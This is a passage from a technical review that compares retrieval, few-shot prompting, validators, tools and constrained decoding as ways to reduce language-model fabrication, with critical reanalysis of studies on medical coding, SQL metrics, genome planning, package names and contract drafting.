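Missing facts cause the opposite error, since a strict rule rejects anything the graph doesn't contain. Li and Song (2026), in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence*, prove that no hard rule based only on an incomplete graph can reject every false path that lacks support and also keep every true one that the graph omits. If the graph contains nothing about either of two claims, a rule that uses only the graph can't distinguish the true one from the false one. One compromise is to treat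 "not in the graph" as unknown instead of false. *Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA* (2026) does this with checks that have three possible results, which keeps correct answers that a yes-or-no check would discard but also lets some unsupported answers through.

### Checking the finished answer

A validator checks the answer after the model has finished, so it can apply rules that are hard to enforce token by token, such as whether two codes may appear on the same record. If the answer fails, the software can withhold it, send it to a person or have the model try again.

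Constrained decoding, which blocks invalid tokens, and retrying until a code is valid can give quite different answers even with the same list of codes. Suppose a model begins with C78.3 in 80% of its attempts, but only 5% of those codes are valid because it nearly always invents the last digit. In the other 20% it begins with C32, the category for cancers that began in the larynx, and 90% of those codes are valid. With constrained decoding, 80% of the answers still begin with C78.3. With retrying, only about 18% do, because valid codes make up 22% of all attempts (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9) and those beginning with C78.3 make up only 4% (0.04 / 0.22 ≈ 0.18). Constrained decoding therefore gives the right beginning more often if C78.3 is correct, but retrying would do better if the model's more common beginning were wrong.

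*GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) tests a validator on business questions such as "What was service revenue last month?" The model answers by writing a database query in SQL. The structured knowledge is a set of company definitions: the formula for each approved metric, the filters it needs, the ways to combine tables, and the rows each user may see.

Pillai compared four systems, all running on Claude Opus 4.8. The direct system received the database layout. The retrieval system received descriptions of tables and columns that matched the question. The definitions system received the approved metrics but no access rules. GROUND received everything, and a validator returned each faulty query to the model with a list of its faults, up to three times. Each cell below gives the result for 100 questions about made-up car-dealer data, then the result for 40 questions about real US vehicle-safety complaints.

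| System | Any measured error | Access violations | Correct results | Tokens per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 79% / 78% | 78% / 33% | 0% / 65% | 2,140 / 1,320 |
| Retrieval | 54% / 68% | 53% / 25% | 0% / 62% | 1,574 / 1,405 |
| Definitions | 40% / 33% | 35% / 33% | 50% / 68% | 6,102 / 3,298 |
| GROUND | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 95% / 100% | 10,714 / 5,229 |

The usual errors in this table were missing filters and showing users rows they weren't allowed to see, rather than fabrication. On the dealer data, none of the four systems ever used a table or column that didn't exist, and at most 1% of questions led to an invented or altered metric. The three simpler systems unsurprisingly broke the access rules, since they had never received them.

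Pillai concludes that access rules have to be enforced because definitions in the prompt are not enough. The experiment doesn't establish this, since every system with the access rules in its prompt also had the validator. The retry figures suggest that the prompt prevented most errors: only 9 of the 82 dealer questions that called for a query needed a second attempt. The validator is still needed to turn a low error rate into a guarantee. But the evaluation used the same checks as the validator, so it was almost certain to measure zero errors and would have missed any error those checks can't detect. The correct results on the real data are stronger evidence, because Pillai wrote those reference queries by hand.

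As a stress test, Pillai wrote 40 harder questions about the same complaints. Sixteen asked for plausible metrics that had no approved definition, such as a "complaint severity index". The prompt did not list these metrics among those to refuse. Four models ran GROUND three times each. In the table, "simpler" is the average of the direct and retrieval systems.

| Model | Invented metric, simpler | Invented metric, GROUND | Correct, simpler | Correct, GROUND |
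| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% | 7.5% | 50% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 4% | 71% | 91% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 1% | 61% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70% | 4% | 32% | 25% |

No model broke a filter or access rule in any run of GROUND. Invented metrics became much rarer but did not disappear. In all three runs, Opus 4.8 made up a formula for year-over-year change instead of declining to answer. The validator could check that a query contained an approved formula and didn't name a banned metric, but an invented metric built from approved parts can presumably pass both checks. Only the two Claude models produced more correct results with GROUND. Llama did slightly worse, perhaps because of the long prompt. Only 63% of its queries ran, compared with 95% for the simpler systems.

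Somebody also has to write the definitions and keep them up to date. In an early version of GROUND, the model searched for the quarter "Q4 2025" when the database stored it as "2025-Q4", so the query returned nothing. Pillai fixed this by adding a rule about dates to the definitions. A working system will need many such repairs. This fault appeared on one of the test questions, so the final score on the dealer data comes partly from questions that the definitions had been adjusted to fit.

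### Letting a tool supply the value

In the strictest arrangement, the model writes a query instead of the value, and the software copies the result into the answer. GROUND gets its figures this way, since the database computes them. The model can't invent the number, but its query may not match the user's question. The direct system's query for last month's service revenue left out the filters and the user's region, so it would have returned a real total for the wrong set of sales.

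A looser version lets the model consult a tool but write the answer itself. *OA-RAG* (Yang, Chen and Gao, 2026) connects a model to a reasoner, a program that works out what follows logically from an ontology. The model can look up a concept, check whether a statement follows, or retrieve everything that meets a condition. In one example, a patient developed liver damage after an operation, and the model first attributed it to the blood transfusion. It then looked up "Halothane hepatitis" in SNOMED CT, a large medical ontology, found the anaesthetic halothane listed as the cause, and corrected its answer.

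If the reasoner returns "not entailed", the statement doesn't follow from the ontology. It may still be true, because ontologies are incomplete. The prompt has to explain this to the model.

OA-RAG greatly improved answers to questions about the ontology itself. Qwen3.5 9B alone got 8.3% of open questions about three ontologies right, compared with 62.0% with OA-RAG. The tool made almost no difference on six sets of medical questions, many from licensing exams. Accuracy was 84.9% with it and 84.7% when the same model only reasoned from memory. The main difficulty was finding the right facts. For open questions, the system retrieved all the required evidence only 23.6% of the time, but when it did, the model usually cited it.

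OA-RAG also labels how well the evidence supports each answer. On the medical questions, 94.9% of Qwen's answers labelled "entailed" were correct, compared with 82.1% of those labelled "supported" and 72.1% of the rest. The label is useful for deciding which answers a person should check first, but it doesn't prove that an answer is correct, because the model assigns the label itself.

### When no valid answer exists

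Suppose a note doesn't name a site, and the model gives "no code" a probability of 0.9. If the rule permits only listed codes, the software redistributes that 0.9 among them, so the output will always be a code. Making "no code" a permitted value fixes this. A validator also needs to accept an answer like "no code", or repeated rejections will push the model towards any answer that passes.

*Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (Niimi, 2026) shows what can happen when a model isn't given the option to say "I don't know". Niimi asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science, a field that publishes much of its best work at conferences. The prompt required the models to fill in every bibliographic field, including volume and page numbers. Each model answered with and without reasoning, except that Gemini's reasoning could only be set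 to a minimum, not turned off. The percentages are shares of the 250 references in each column.

| Reference | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini, minimal reasoning | Gemini, high reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real, but not from a journal | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real, but altered to look like a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Invented | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
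| The rest | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |

(The paper's table of errors has 8.8% for the first figure in the "Invented" row, but its counts give 20 of 250.)

With reasoning, the models broke the journal rule much less often but altered more references to real papers to fit it. For example, one of the models, GPT-5.2 or Gemini, listed Autoformer, a well-known NeurIPS conference paper, as an IEEE journal article and added a volume and issue number. An altered reference is harder to catch than an invented one because a search for the title finds a real paper. The increase in altered references was statistically significant for both models, but the increase in invented references was significant only for Gemini.

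Niimi describes this as trading honest rule-breaking for distortion. The bottom row, which Niimi doesn't discuss, suggests a milder reading. It should consist of real journal articles, some with small errors, and it grew far more than the distorted and invented references did, so most of the improvement in following the rule seems genuine. The study tests reasoning under a strict constraint, but it has no arm without the journal rule, so it can't show how much distortion the rule itself causes. The rule was also only an instruction in the prompt. Niimi's advice to allow "I don't know" or a fixed fallback answer is sensible for any of the five forms.

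### Do format restrictions hurt reasoning?

Many systems require output in JSON, a format of named fields that other programs can read. Tam and colleagues, in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), reported that strict formats made models worse at reasoning tasks. The loss nearly vanished when a model answered freely first and a second step converted the answer to the required format. On a medical diagnosis task, however, Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON mode, which they attributed to the smaller set of possible answers.

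Kurt disputed the result in *Say What You Mean*, a reply from a company that sells software for structured output. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Kurt's objection was that the constrained and unconstrained tests were not comparable. If one test has a different prompt or gives the model less room to reason, a lower score can't be attributed to blocking tokens.

Later studies still found losses. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), plain constrained decoding did worse than letting the model reason freely and constraining only the answer. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026), a model had to correct its own work in a fixed structure, and accuracy fell from 50% to 38%. Twenty-three answers went from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.059). *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest for models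 with fewer than three billion parameters, because following a schema can take up much of their limited capacity. The concern is that an answer can be wrong even when its format is valid.

Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and required format the same and only turned blocking on or off. Across models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy was at least as good with blocking. They also often saw lower scores when a model had to reason inside a JSON field, but they attribute this to the prompt and format rather than the blocking. This is the best-controlled evidence so far, though it comes from mathematics and letter puzzles with simple formats. Their proof assumes the reasoning stays fixed, but the dispute is about whether the format changes it, so the proof alone doesn't settle the matter.

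Whether the prompt or the blocking is at fault, the remedy is to let the model reason in ordinary text and constrain only the final answer. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, a version that could start the constrained answer too early lost over 30% on school mathematics problems. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) points out that if the model runs out of tokens while it is still reasoning, the constrained part never begins and the answer is empty. Testers should count these empty answers separately from refusals.

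## What studies found when they compared or combined the methods

Most studies compare one method with a model given no help. Choosing between methods requires studies that test several of them on the same questions with the same models. Four studies from 2026 come close, but each leaves out at least one of the three methods. They cover medical coding, genome engineering, reading material and contract drafting.

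### Medical coding

Born and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to find the medical phrases in hospital discharge summaries and give each one its code from the medical ontology SNOMED CT. The test set had 68 summaries with 24,087 labelled phrases. Every model did the task in four settings:

- End to end: the model listed each phrase with its exact character positions and its code.
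- Mention: the model copied out each phrase with its code, and a program worked out the positions.
- Given phrases: the model received the correct phrases and only had to supply the codes.
- Retrieval: the model copied out the phrases without codes. A program then found the five SNOMED CT concepts whose names were closest in meaning to each phrase, and the model picked one.

Without retrieval, 10.9–19.3% of the codes in the output did not exist in the current US edition. The paper's headline range of 20–55% counts distinct codes. With retrieval, GPT-5.2 invented no codes and the two Claude models invented one each, for "leptomeningeal enhancement" and "foot drop". This part of the result is solid because anyone can check whether a code exists by looking it up in the official list.

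The effect on accuracy is much less clear. In each cell below, the mention setting comes first and retrieval second.

| Model | Invented codes | F1 | Character overlap | Overlap, with credit for near misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.6% / 0% | 55.4% / 18.7% | 5.4% / 11.7% | 25.5% / 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9% / 0.003% | 61.2% / 22.6% | 9.0% / 14.6% | 27.3% / 45.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.8% / 0.003% | 44.1% / 22.1% | 4.8% / 14.1% | 17.1% / 43.1% |

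F1 fell by at least half for every model, and Born and colleagues conclude that retrieval severely limits how many concepts a model can find. But character overlap, which measures how closely a model's labels match the correct ones, rose for every model.

The two measures could disagree because they average differently. Overlap gives every concept equal weight, so a rare disease counts as much as a routine blood test. Retrieval may have helped with rare concepts and hurt with common ones. Many common phrases in these summaries are laboratory abbreviations such as MCH and RDW. The program searched for each phrase without its context, so for these it had only three letters to match.

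The F1 scores may also not be comparable. When GPT-5.2 was given the correct phrases, it assigned the right code to 29.8% of them. In the mention setting, where it also had to find the phrases, its recall was 45.0%. A higher figure there would be surprising if recall required the right code. The mention score may give credit for finding a phrase even when the code is wrong, in which case the fall from 55.4% to 18.7% overstates the loss in performance.

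Born and colleagues did not tune the retrieval system, because they mainly wanted to see its effect on invented codes. They fixed the number of candidates at five, used no reranker and did not report how often the right concept was among the five. A better search might recover much of the lost accuracy.

All but one of the researchers work only for Emtelligent, a company that sells a competing coding system, and the company's software helped label the test set. Claude Haiku 4.5 then removed 13% of the labels that the software had added. The researchers acknowledge that this labelling favours the company's system, which had an F1 score of 89.9%. The bias most affects the comparison between that system and the language models. It has less effect on the comparison between retrieval and memory, and does not affect the count of invented codes.

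### Forced answers and a missing validator

The retrieval prompt also told the model to output a row of zeros if no candidate fitted, while the mention prompt gave it no way to decline. This difference probably doesn't explain the drop in invented codes, because the end-to-end prompt also offered the row of zeros and the models still invented 12.2–18.8% of their codes.

GPT-5.2 and Sonnet invented more codes when given the correct phrases than in any other setting, a result Born and colleagues call paradoxical. The models' inability to decline may explain it. The prompt required exactly one numeric code for every phrase on the list, so the models had to guess when they didn't know a code. A model that picks its own phrases can skip those it can't code.

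The study did not test a validator, but its figures show that rejecting every nonexistent code in the given-phrases setting would have left the number of right answers unchanged. The share of codes that were right would have risen from 29.8% to 34.8% for GPT-5.2, from 38.8% to 48.1% for Sonnet and from 45.3% to 52.4% for Opus. About half to two thirds of the accepted codes would still have been wrong.

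Such a validator would barely have needed the official list. The last digit of a SNOMED CT code is a check digit, computed from the others, and the models usually got it wrong. Nearly all of the distinct invented codes broke this or another formatting rule, so simple arithmetic would have caught them. The paper's conclusion gives the share as about a third, but its tables support the higher figure. If the only aim is to keep nonexistent codes out of a database, a validator takes far less work than retrieval. Retrieval is worth the extra work if it also produces more correct codes. The overlap scores suggest that it does, but the F1 scores contradict this.

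### Genome writing: instructions and tools

Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *PEN-STACK*, tested the strictest form of structured constraint, in which only a tool may supply a value. They studied genome writing, the insertion of whole genes at chosen places in human DNA. Each of their 40 planning goals required six quantities (240 per model) that only specialised software can compute, such as a safety score for the site and the expected number of insertions in the wrong place.

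Each model was tested under three conditions. In the first, it had no tools and was instructed to fill in all six fields. In the second, it still had no tools but was instructed not to make up values. In the third, it could call the PEN-STACK tools, and a program compared every number in its answer with the result of a direct call to the same tool. A number counted as fabricated if no tool call had produced it.

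| Model | Fabricated, plain prompt | Fabricated, told not to | Fabricated, with tools | Resolved by a tool | Resolved with a number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 237 of 240 | 0 of 240 | 0 | 81.3% | 53.8% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super 120B | 240 of 240 | 0 of 240 | 0 | 83.8% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 233 of 240 | 5 of 240 | 0 | 27.1% | 20.4% |

The rates of 97.1–100% in the first column mostly show that the models followed instructions, because the prompt demanded six values that they had no way to obtain. The rates are therefore weak evidence about everyday use.

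One added instruction removed nearly all of the fabrication. Ali and colleagues argue that this is still no guarantee, and they are right that zero cases in a sample don't prove a rate of zero. With no fabrications in n trials, the upper end of the 95% interval they use is

3.84 / (n + 3.84)

For 240 quantities, this gives an upper limit of 1.6%. But the six quantities in a plan come from a single response, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Counting the 40 responses instead raises the limit to 8.8%, which makes the instruction look considerably less safe.

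The paper also concludes that nobody can know in advance which models will obey such an instruction. Its evidence is that Qwen fabricated five values, but the difference between five and zero could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The warning is sensible, but three models are too few to establish it.

For Claude and Nemotron, the instruction and the tools did equally well on fabrication but differed greatly in usefulness. Without tools, any number counted as fabricated, so a model could get a perfect score only by supplying none. With tools, the two models supplied more than half of the numbers.

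The share resolved by a tool is higher than the share resolved with a number because it includes replies that a value was unavailable. As configured, the tools could return only four of the six quantities, so no model could have supplied more than 66.7% of the numbers. Nemotron obtained all four on 34 of the 40 goals and Claude on 30. Qwen, which had a perfect record on fabrication, obtained all four on only one. Each model called no tools on two or three goals and passed the fabrication check on those because it stated no numbers.

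A number from a tool can also be a poor estimate. One PEN-STACK tool predicts how strongly an inserted gene will be expressed. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.57 with real measurements when it used detailed data about the site, but a similar model reached only about 0.16 with the coarser data that the system uses by default. The software labels these default predictions as unvalidated, which is good practice, but they can be inaccurate even when the fabrication rate is zero.

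Ali and colleagues tried a simple retrieval system on only six questions, three of them about an enzyme that doesn't exist. The retrieval system produced unsupported facts and PEN-STACK did not, but the paper's main text gives no counts. Six questions are too few to show that tools beat retrieval, particularly when the same team built both systems. The team also wrote the goals, the prompts and the scoring rule, and did not test any frontier models.

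### Reading material: retrieval and prompting styles

*Combining Retrieval-Augmented Text Generation with LLMs for Reading Content Recommendations* (Kim and Maciag, 2026) tested both few-shot examples and retrieval. Three models (Llama 4 Scout, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B) wrote short texts for learners, each answering one of 30 questions from Natural Questions at a set reading level. Kim and Maciag tried three prompting styles (no examples, a few examples, and instructions to reason step by step), with and without web search results in the prompt.

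A judge model, GPT-4.1, scored each text for relevance and groundedness (whether it was based on the supplied information). Retrieval raised groundedness by 31 percentage points for each of the three models. Across the prompting styles, the gain ranged from 26 to 35 points and was largest with few-shot examples. With retrieval, the three styles scored about the same, and step-by-step reasoning did best overall. On these measures, adding retrieval mattered more than the choice of prompting style.

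The three equal gains are evidence against the idea that retrieval's benefit depends strongly on the model, but the measure itself may have produced much of the similarity. A text counted as grounded only if it was linked to at least one retrieved fact and supported by the facts supplied. A text written without retrieval could hardly meet either condition, even if everything in it was true, so any model would gain on this measure once it had search results.

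Kim and Maciag interpret the gain as strong evidence that hallucinations come mainly from missing context. To test that, they would have needed to check the texts from both conditions against the same outside facts. A text generated without retrieval could then have scored well if it was accurate, and the remaining gain would have measured retrieval's effect on accuracy.

A sample of 30 questions is also too small to show that the gains are equal, because two models' real gains could easily differ by ten points without the test detecting it. The paper also reports that the larger models did better than the smaller one without retrieval, and that this gap largely disappeared with retrieval. Equal gains would have preserved the gap, so either it closed on relevance alone or the smaller model gained more than the averages suggest.

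### Contract drafting: adding constraints to retrieval

Kumar, Kshirsagar and Ryan (2026), in *CA-RAG*, combined retrieval with structured knowledge to draft data-sharing agreements, the contracts under which organisations exchange personal data. They worry about omissions where, for example, a search for "third-party transfer policy" may return general passages about sharing data but miss the rule that the recipient must set a retention period.

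Their system, CA-RAG, looks up each section of the agreement in an ontology and a knowledge graph before it searches. For the section on third-party transfers, it adds concepts such as "Data Recipient" and "Audit Trail" to the query, along with obligations such as incident response and retention periods. The model then receives the retrieved passages and the list of constraints, and writes the section.

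Three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, drafted agreements for healthcare, finance and education. The search program, documents and number of passages stayed the same, so this was a well-controlled test of adding constraints to retrieval. In one version of the test, the model received the constraints but the search did not use them.

| Who received the constraints | Required clauses covered | Compliance (0–1) | Overall score (0–1) |
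| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody (plain retrieval) | 75.9% | 0.657 | 0.646 |
| The model only | 78.7% | 0.668 | 0.652 |
| The search and the model (CA-RAG) | 77.8% | 0.673 | 0.657 |

Compliance combines five automatic checks of the agreement's contents. The overall score is 70% compliance and 30% similarity to a reference agreement.

The constraints improved the search, raising the share of relevant passages among the top six from 52.7% to 56.9%, according to hand labels. The finished agreements improved much less. In a paired test, CA-RAG's overall score was 0.012 higher than plain retrieval's (0.003 to 0.021), and its lead over giving the constraints only to the model could be due to chance (−0.001 to 0.020). The coverage percentages are consistent with a checklist of 38 clauses, so the 1.9-point gap between plain retrieval and CA-RAG would be less than one clause per agreement.

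Results by subject also suggest that the search was not the main reason for the gain. CA-RAG's average advantage over plain retrieval was 0.023 in finance, 0.007 in education and 0.003 in healthcare. Yet in finance, its search found less direct evidence for the required clauses than plain retrieval did, so the benefit there probably came from showing the model the constraints. Testing a version in which only the search used the constraints would have settled the question.

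The advantage was similar for each model, between 0.009 and 0.012 when averaged over the three subjects. Here the subject made more difference than the model, although all three models are small and of similar ability.

None of these scores measures fabrication. The clause checker checks for an answer to each item on its list, so an agreement with an invented retention period of seven years could pass. Pushing a model to cover every required clause might even encourage such inventions when the documents contain no suitable text. Kumar and colleagues show that structured knowledge can make retrieval slightly more complete, but a separate test is needed to show whether it reduces fabrication.

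### Software packages: retrieval and blocking

Djire and colleagues tested seven defences against invented software package names on eight small models and four programming languages, with 1,000 prompts per language. The retrieval defence added package information from the registry to the prompt. It lowered the rate of invented names in 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language, and left it unchanged or raised it in the other 14.

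Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, gave the best average balance between fewer fabrications and useful recommendations. It gives the model no new information and takes no extra effort to try, so it is a fairer baseline for retrieval than a model that picks tokens partly at random.

Retrieval was more useful against hostile prompts. When Djire and colleagues put made-up package names into the question, the fabrication rate rose by up to 45 percentage points. On these prompts, retrieval and asking the model to revise its own answer both did better than any method that only changes how the software picks tokens.

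Retrieval did little to reduce invented package names, but it almost eliminated invented medical codes and, in tests by Yuan and colleagues, removed most invented skill names. In the medical-code and skill-name studies, the prompt told the model to choose from the retrieved list. This may explain the difference, since a model given a list only as background may still produce names that aren't on it. The tasks and models also differed, so this explanation needs a direct test that uses the same retrieved names and varies only the instruction.

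Constrained decoding doesn't rely on the model following instructions. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used it to restrict package names to an approved list, and invented names fell to zero for all five models tested. The method added 0.05 to 0.3 seconds per response and did not reduce the models' scores on a standard programming test.

The guarantee covers only installation commands, because the blocking starts when the model writes one. An invented package name elsewhere in the answer still gets through. If the approved list is a copy of the public registry, it will also include any malicious package that an attacker has already registered under a name that models often invent.

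### Ontologies with and without examples

A few smaller studies combine structured knowledge with prompting. In *Extracting ontology-compliant knowledge from scientific text describing irradiated materials* (2026), several models turned scientific passages into knowledge graphs, with the ontology in the prompt. All of them added plausible details that the passages didn't contain, particularly when the prompt had no worked examples and when the passage had too little information. The examples also helped the models follow the format for values and tell similar properties apart. The researchers picked the examples by hand so that nearly every property appeared in at least one, which is more care than most developers will take.

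*Enhancing Manufacturing Knowledge Access with LLMs and Context-aware Prompting* (2025), by contrast, reports that the prompting technique had no significant effect on the hallucination rate. GPT-3.5 wrote database queries using parts of an ontology, and the researchers checked whether each term in a query existed in that ontology. The result comes from one old model and may not apply to current ones.

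Some systems combine the methods without comparing them. The system in *Heterogeneous LLM Methods for Ontology Learning* (2025) finds the three labelled examples closest to each new term and adds them to the prompt. Retrieving the examples raised recall by about 1.3 percentage points. In another task, the system forces the output into a fixed format. The design is useful, but the paper doesn't report a fabrication rate for each part, so readers can't use it to choose between them.

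### The comparison that is missing

Searches of arXiv for papers from mid-2025 onwards found no study that tested retrieval, few-shot examples and a structured constraint on the same questions with several models. Such a study may exist in a medical or engineering journal.

Combining results from separate studies is a poor substitute for comparing the methods within one study, because even the starting rates differ. For example, Liu and colleagues quote an earlier test in which retrieval cut DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's rate of invented packages from 16.14% to 12.24%. In their own tests, the same model's rate was 11.6% before they applied any blocking. Comparing the 12.24% with the 11.6% would wrongly suggest that retrieval makes the model invent more packages.

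The table lists what each study covered, including the aviation study by Nanyonga and colleagues and Pillai's GROUND from earlier sections.

| Study | Task | Models | Methods covered | Main measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Born and colleagues | Medical coding | 3 | Retrieval | Invented codes, accuracy |
| Ali and colleagues | Genome writing | 3 | Tools, an instruction not to fabricate, retrieval on six questions | Fabricated quantities |
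| Kim and Maciag | Reading material | 3 | Retrieval, few-shot examples | Groundedness, relevance |
| Kumar and colleagues | Data-sharing agreements | 3 | Retrieval, ontology and knowledge graph | Compliance, missing clauses |
| Djire and colleagues | Package names | 8 | Retrieval, self-revision, five decoding methods | Invented packages, usefulness |
| Liu and colleagues | Package names | 5 | Constrained decoding | Invented packages |
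| *Extracting ontology-compliant knowledge from scientific text describing irradiated materials* | Knowledge graphs from text | Several | Ontology in the prompt, few-shot examples | Match to the ontology |
| *Enhancing Manufacturing Knowledge Access with LLMs and Context-aware Prompting* | Database queries | 1 | Ontology in the prompt, prompting techniques | Terms outside the ontology |
| Nanyonga and colleagues | Aviation accident reports | 2 | Fixed and selected few-shot examples | Concepts, relations, quotations |
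| Pillai | Business questions | 4 | Retrieval, definitions with a validator | Invented metrics, correct results |

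## Why the same method helps one model more than another

A remedy can work well on one model, do nothing for a second and harm a third. *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation* (Challa, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports all three outcomes from one experiment. Three models wrote records of imaginary lung-cancer patients, which can be used to train other software without exposing real patients' data. Each record had to fill in a template with eight required parts, including the cancer's stage, its medical codes, the treatment and a written summary. When testing retrieval, the researchers also included in the prompt the two closest matches from about 2,000 abstracts of lung-cancer papers.

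Three validators checked each record:

- The schema validator rejected a record if any required field was missing or empty.
- The ontology validator rejected a record if it contained no recognisable term from SNOMED CT, the medical ontology.
- The logic validator applied staging rules. Lung cancer that has spread to distant organs is always stage IV, for example, so a record that put such a cancer at stage II failed. A record with no stage at all could also fail.

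The table shows how many records passed all three.

| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 128 of 128 (100%) | 128 of 128 (100%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 168 of 192 (87.5%) | 160 of 160 (100%) |
| ClinicalCamel 70B, a medical model | 44 of 192 (22.9%) | 22 of 160 (13.8%) |

Without retrieval, the schema validator rejected 148 records, all from ClinicalCamel. The ontology validator rejected 24 more, all from Llama, and the logic validator rejected none of the rest. That zero depends on the order of the checks. About 117 of ClinicalCamel's rejected records also broke the logic rules, so if the logic validator had run first, it would have rejected those and left only about 31 for the schema validator.

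### How solid the oncology result is

An unrealistic record, such as one with an absurd treatment, could pass the validators. The patients are also imaginary, so these figures are not fabrication rates. Challa and colleagues also trained a small model on each set of records and tested it on 737 real lung-cancer reports. None of these models did better than always guessing the most common value, whether or not validators had checked the training records.

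The three models were also tested under different conditions. OpenAI's software forced GPT-4o to output valid JSON, while the other two models ran locally without that constraint. The study left out a further 64 calls to GPT-4o that returned nothing. Counting them as failures would lower GPT-4o's result without retrieval from 100% to 67%. In the retrieval arm, 64 calls for Llama and ClinicalCamel fell back on a simpler keyword search. All three models are also well behind current ones.

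Llama's gain may come mostly from one unusual run without retrieval. In three other runs without retrieval, all 576 of its records passed every validator. The online service that finds medical terms may have failed on the 24 rejected records, since a complete lung-cancer record would almost certainly contain at least one recognisable term. Across all four runs, 96.9% of Llama's records passed without retrieval, which would shrink the gain from 12.5 percentage points to about three.

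ClinicalCamel's drop is odd too, because no output after the first 85 records contained any medical terms. The 22 records that passed must therefore all be among those 85, a pass rate of 26%, which is slightly better than without retrieval. Challa and colleagues suspect that the prompts exceeded some length limit or clashed with the prompt template. But the experiment cycled through the same 32 combinations of tumour size and spread, so long prompts should have appeared throughout. A software fault partway through seems at least as likely. Retrieval may still have done some harm before that point, because 38 of the first 85 records had sparser medical vocabulary than the records written without retrieval.

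The advice to test retrieval separately on each model is sound even if these figures don't hold up, because other studies also found large differences between models. At least five properties of a model could cause these differences, and each needs its own test.

### Room for improvement

A model that rarely fails has little to gain. GPT-4o could not score above 100%, whatever the abstracts contained. The five recent models Churilov tested invented at most about 5% of the packages they mentioned, so even a perfect method could lower their rates by only about five points. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2024) reported an average rate of 21.7% for open models, which had much more room to improve.

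But room for improvement can't fully explain the difference. Spracklen and colleagues tried two remedies on the same two models. For retrieval, they added five statements to the prompt, each giving the name of a real Python package and what it could be used for. For self-checking, they asked the model whether each package it had named was valid, then had it answer again without the ones it rejected, repeating this up to five times. The table gives invented packages as a share of all packages named.

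| Remedy | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Retrieval | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Self-checking | 13.0% | 25.5% |

CodeLlama had more room for improvement and, as expected, gained more from retrieval than DeepSeek. Self-checking barely helped CodeLlama but lowered DeepSeek's fabrication rate by about a fifth. A separate test of whether the models could tell if a package existed explains the difference. CodeLlama tended to call nearly everything valid, so it found few of the packages it had invented and could remove few of them. DeepSeek was right more than 75% of the time.

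Differences between tasks are easy to mistake for differences between models. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), retrieval changed the rate of invented packages for the Rust programming language by −1.9, −1.0 and +0.3 points on three models, while self-checking lowered it by two to three points on all three. Djire and colleagues found that retrieval cut the Rust rate by an average of 24.9 points across eight models. Both teams supplied five packages per prompt, but the first team had the models write code, while Djire and colleagues asked only for a list of packages. Someone comparing one model from each paper would probably attribute the effect of the task to the model.

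To test for room for improvement, compare the remedy's effect only on questions that both models get wrong without help. Pick those questions from one set of runs and measure the effect on another, because some wrong answers are bad luck and would improve on a second try anyway. If the remedy now helps both models equally, the original gap came from their different starting points. (Whether two gains count as equal can also depend on whether they are measured in percentage points or as proportions.)

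### What the model already knows

Two models with the same error rate can have learned different facts, and retrieval is most useful for facts a model hasn't learned. Mallen and colleagues (2022) showed this in *When Not to Trust Language Models* with 14,000 questions about people, places and works of varying fame. They gave ten models each question on its own and then with the top paragraph from a Wikipedia search. Retrieval helped most with obscure subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a small model (2.7 billion parameters) with retrieval beat GPT-3 without it.

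Retrieval could make answers about well-known subjects worse. Overall, it corrected 17% of GPT-3's answers and made 10% wrong that had been right. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer for 88% of the questions where retrieval corrected the model, but for only 14% of those where it introduced an error.

These figures show how a model's knowledge changes the benefit. Let k be the share of questions that the model gets right from memory, g the share of the others that retrieval corrects, and h the share of known answers that it spoils. Then

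change in accuracy = g · (1 − k) − h · k

GPT-3 got 34% of the answers right from memory. Search corrected 17 of the 66 points it had missed (g = 26%) and turned 10 of the 34 it had right into errors (h = 29%), for a net gain of seven points. If g and h stayed the same, a model that knew more than g/(g + h), or about 47%, of the answers would do worse with this search system than without it. A stronger model would probably be better at ignoring a useless paragraph, so the real threshold may be higher.

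Mallen and colleagues also tried searching only for obscure subjects, judged by Wikipedia page views. Small models still did best when the system searched for nearly every question, but GPT-3, with one of the search methods, did best when it searched for only 40% of them. These models are now very old, but the reasoning still applies. The larynx code C78.31 is new, so k is close to zero for every model trained before the current edition, and differences in knowledge between models should matter little. They would matter much more for a common code, such as the one for high blood pressure.

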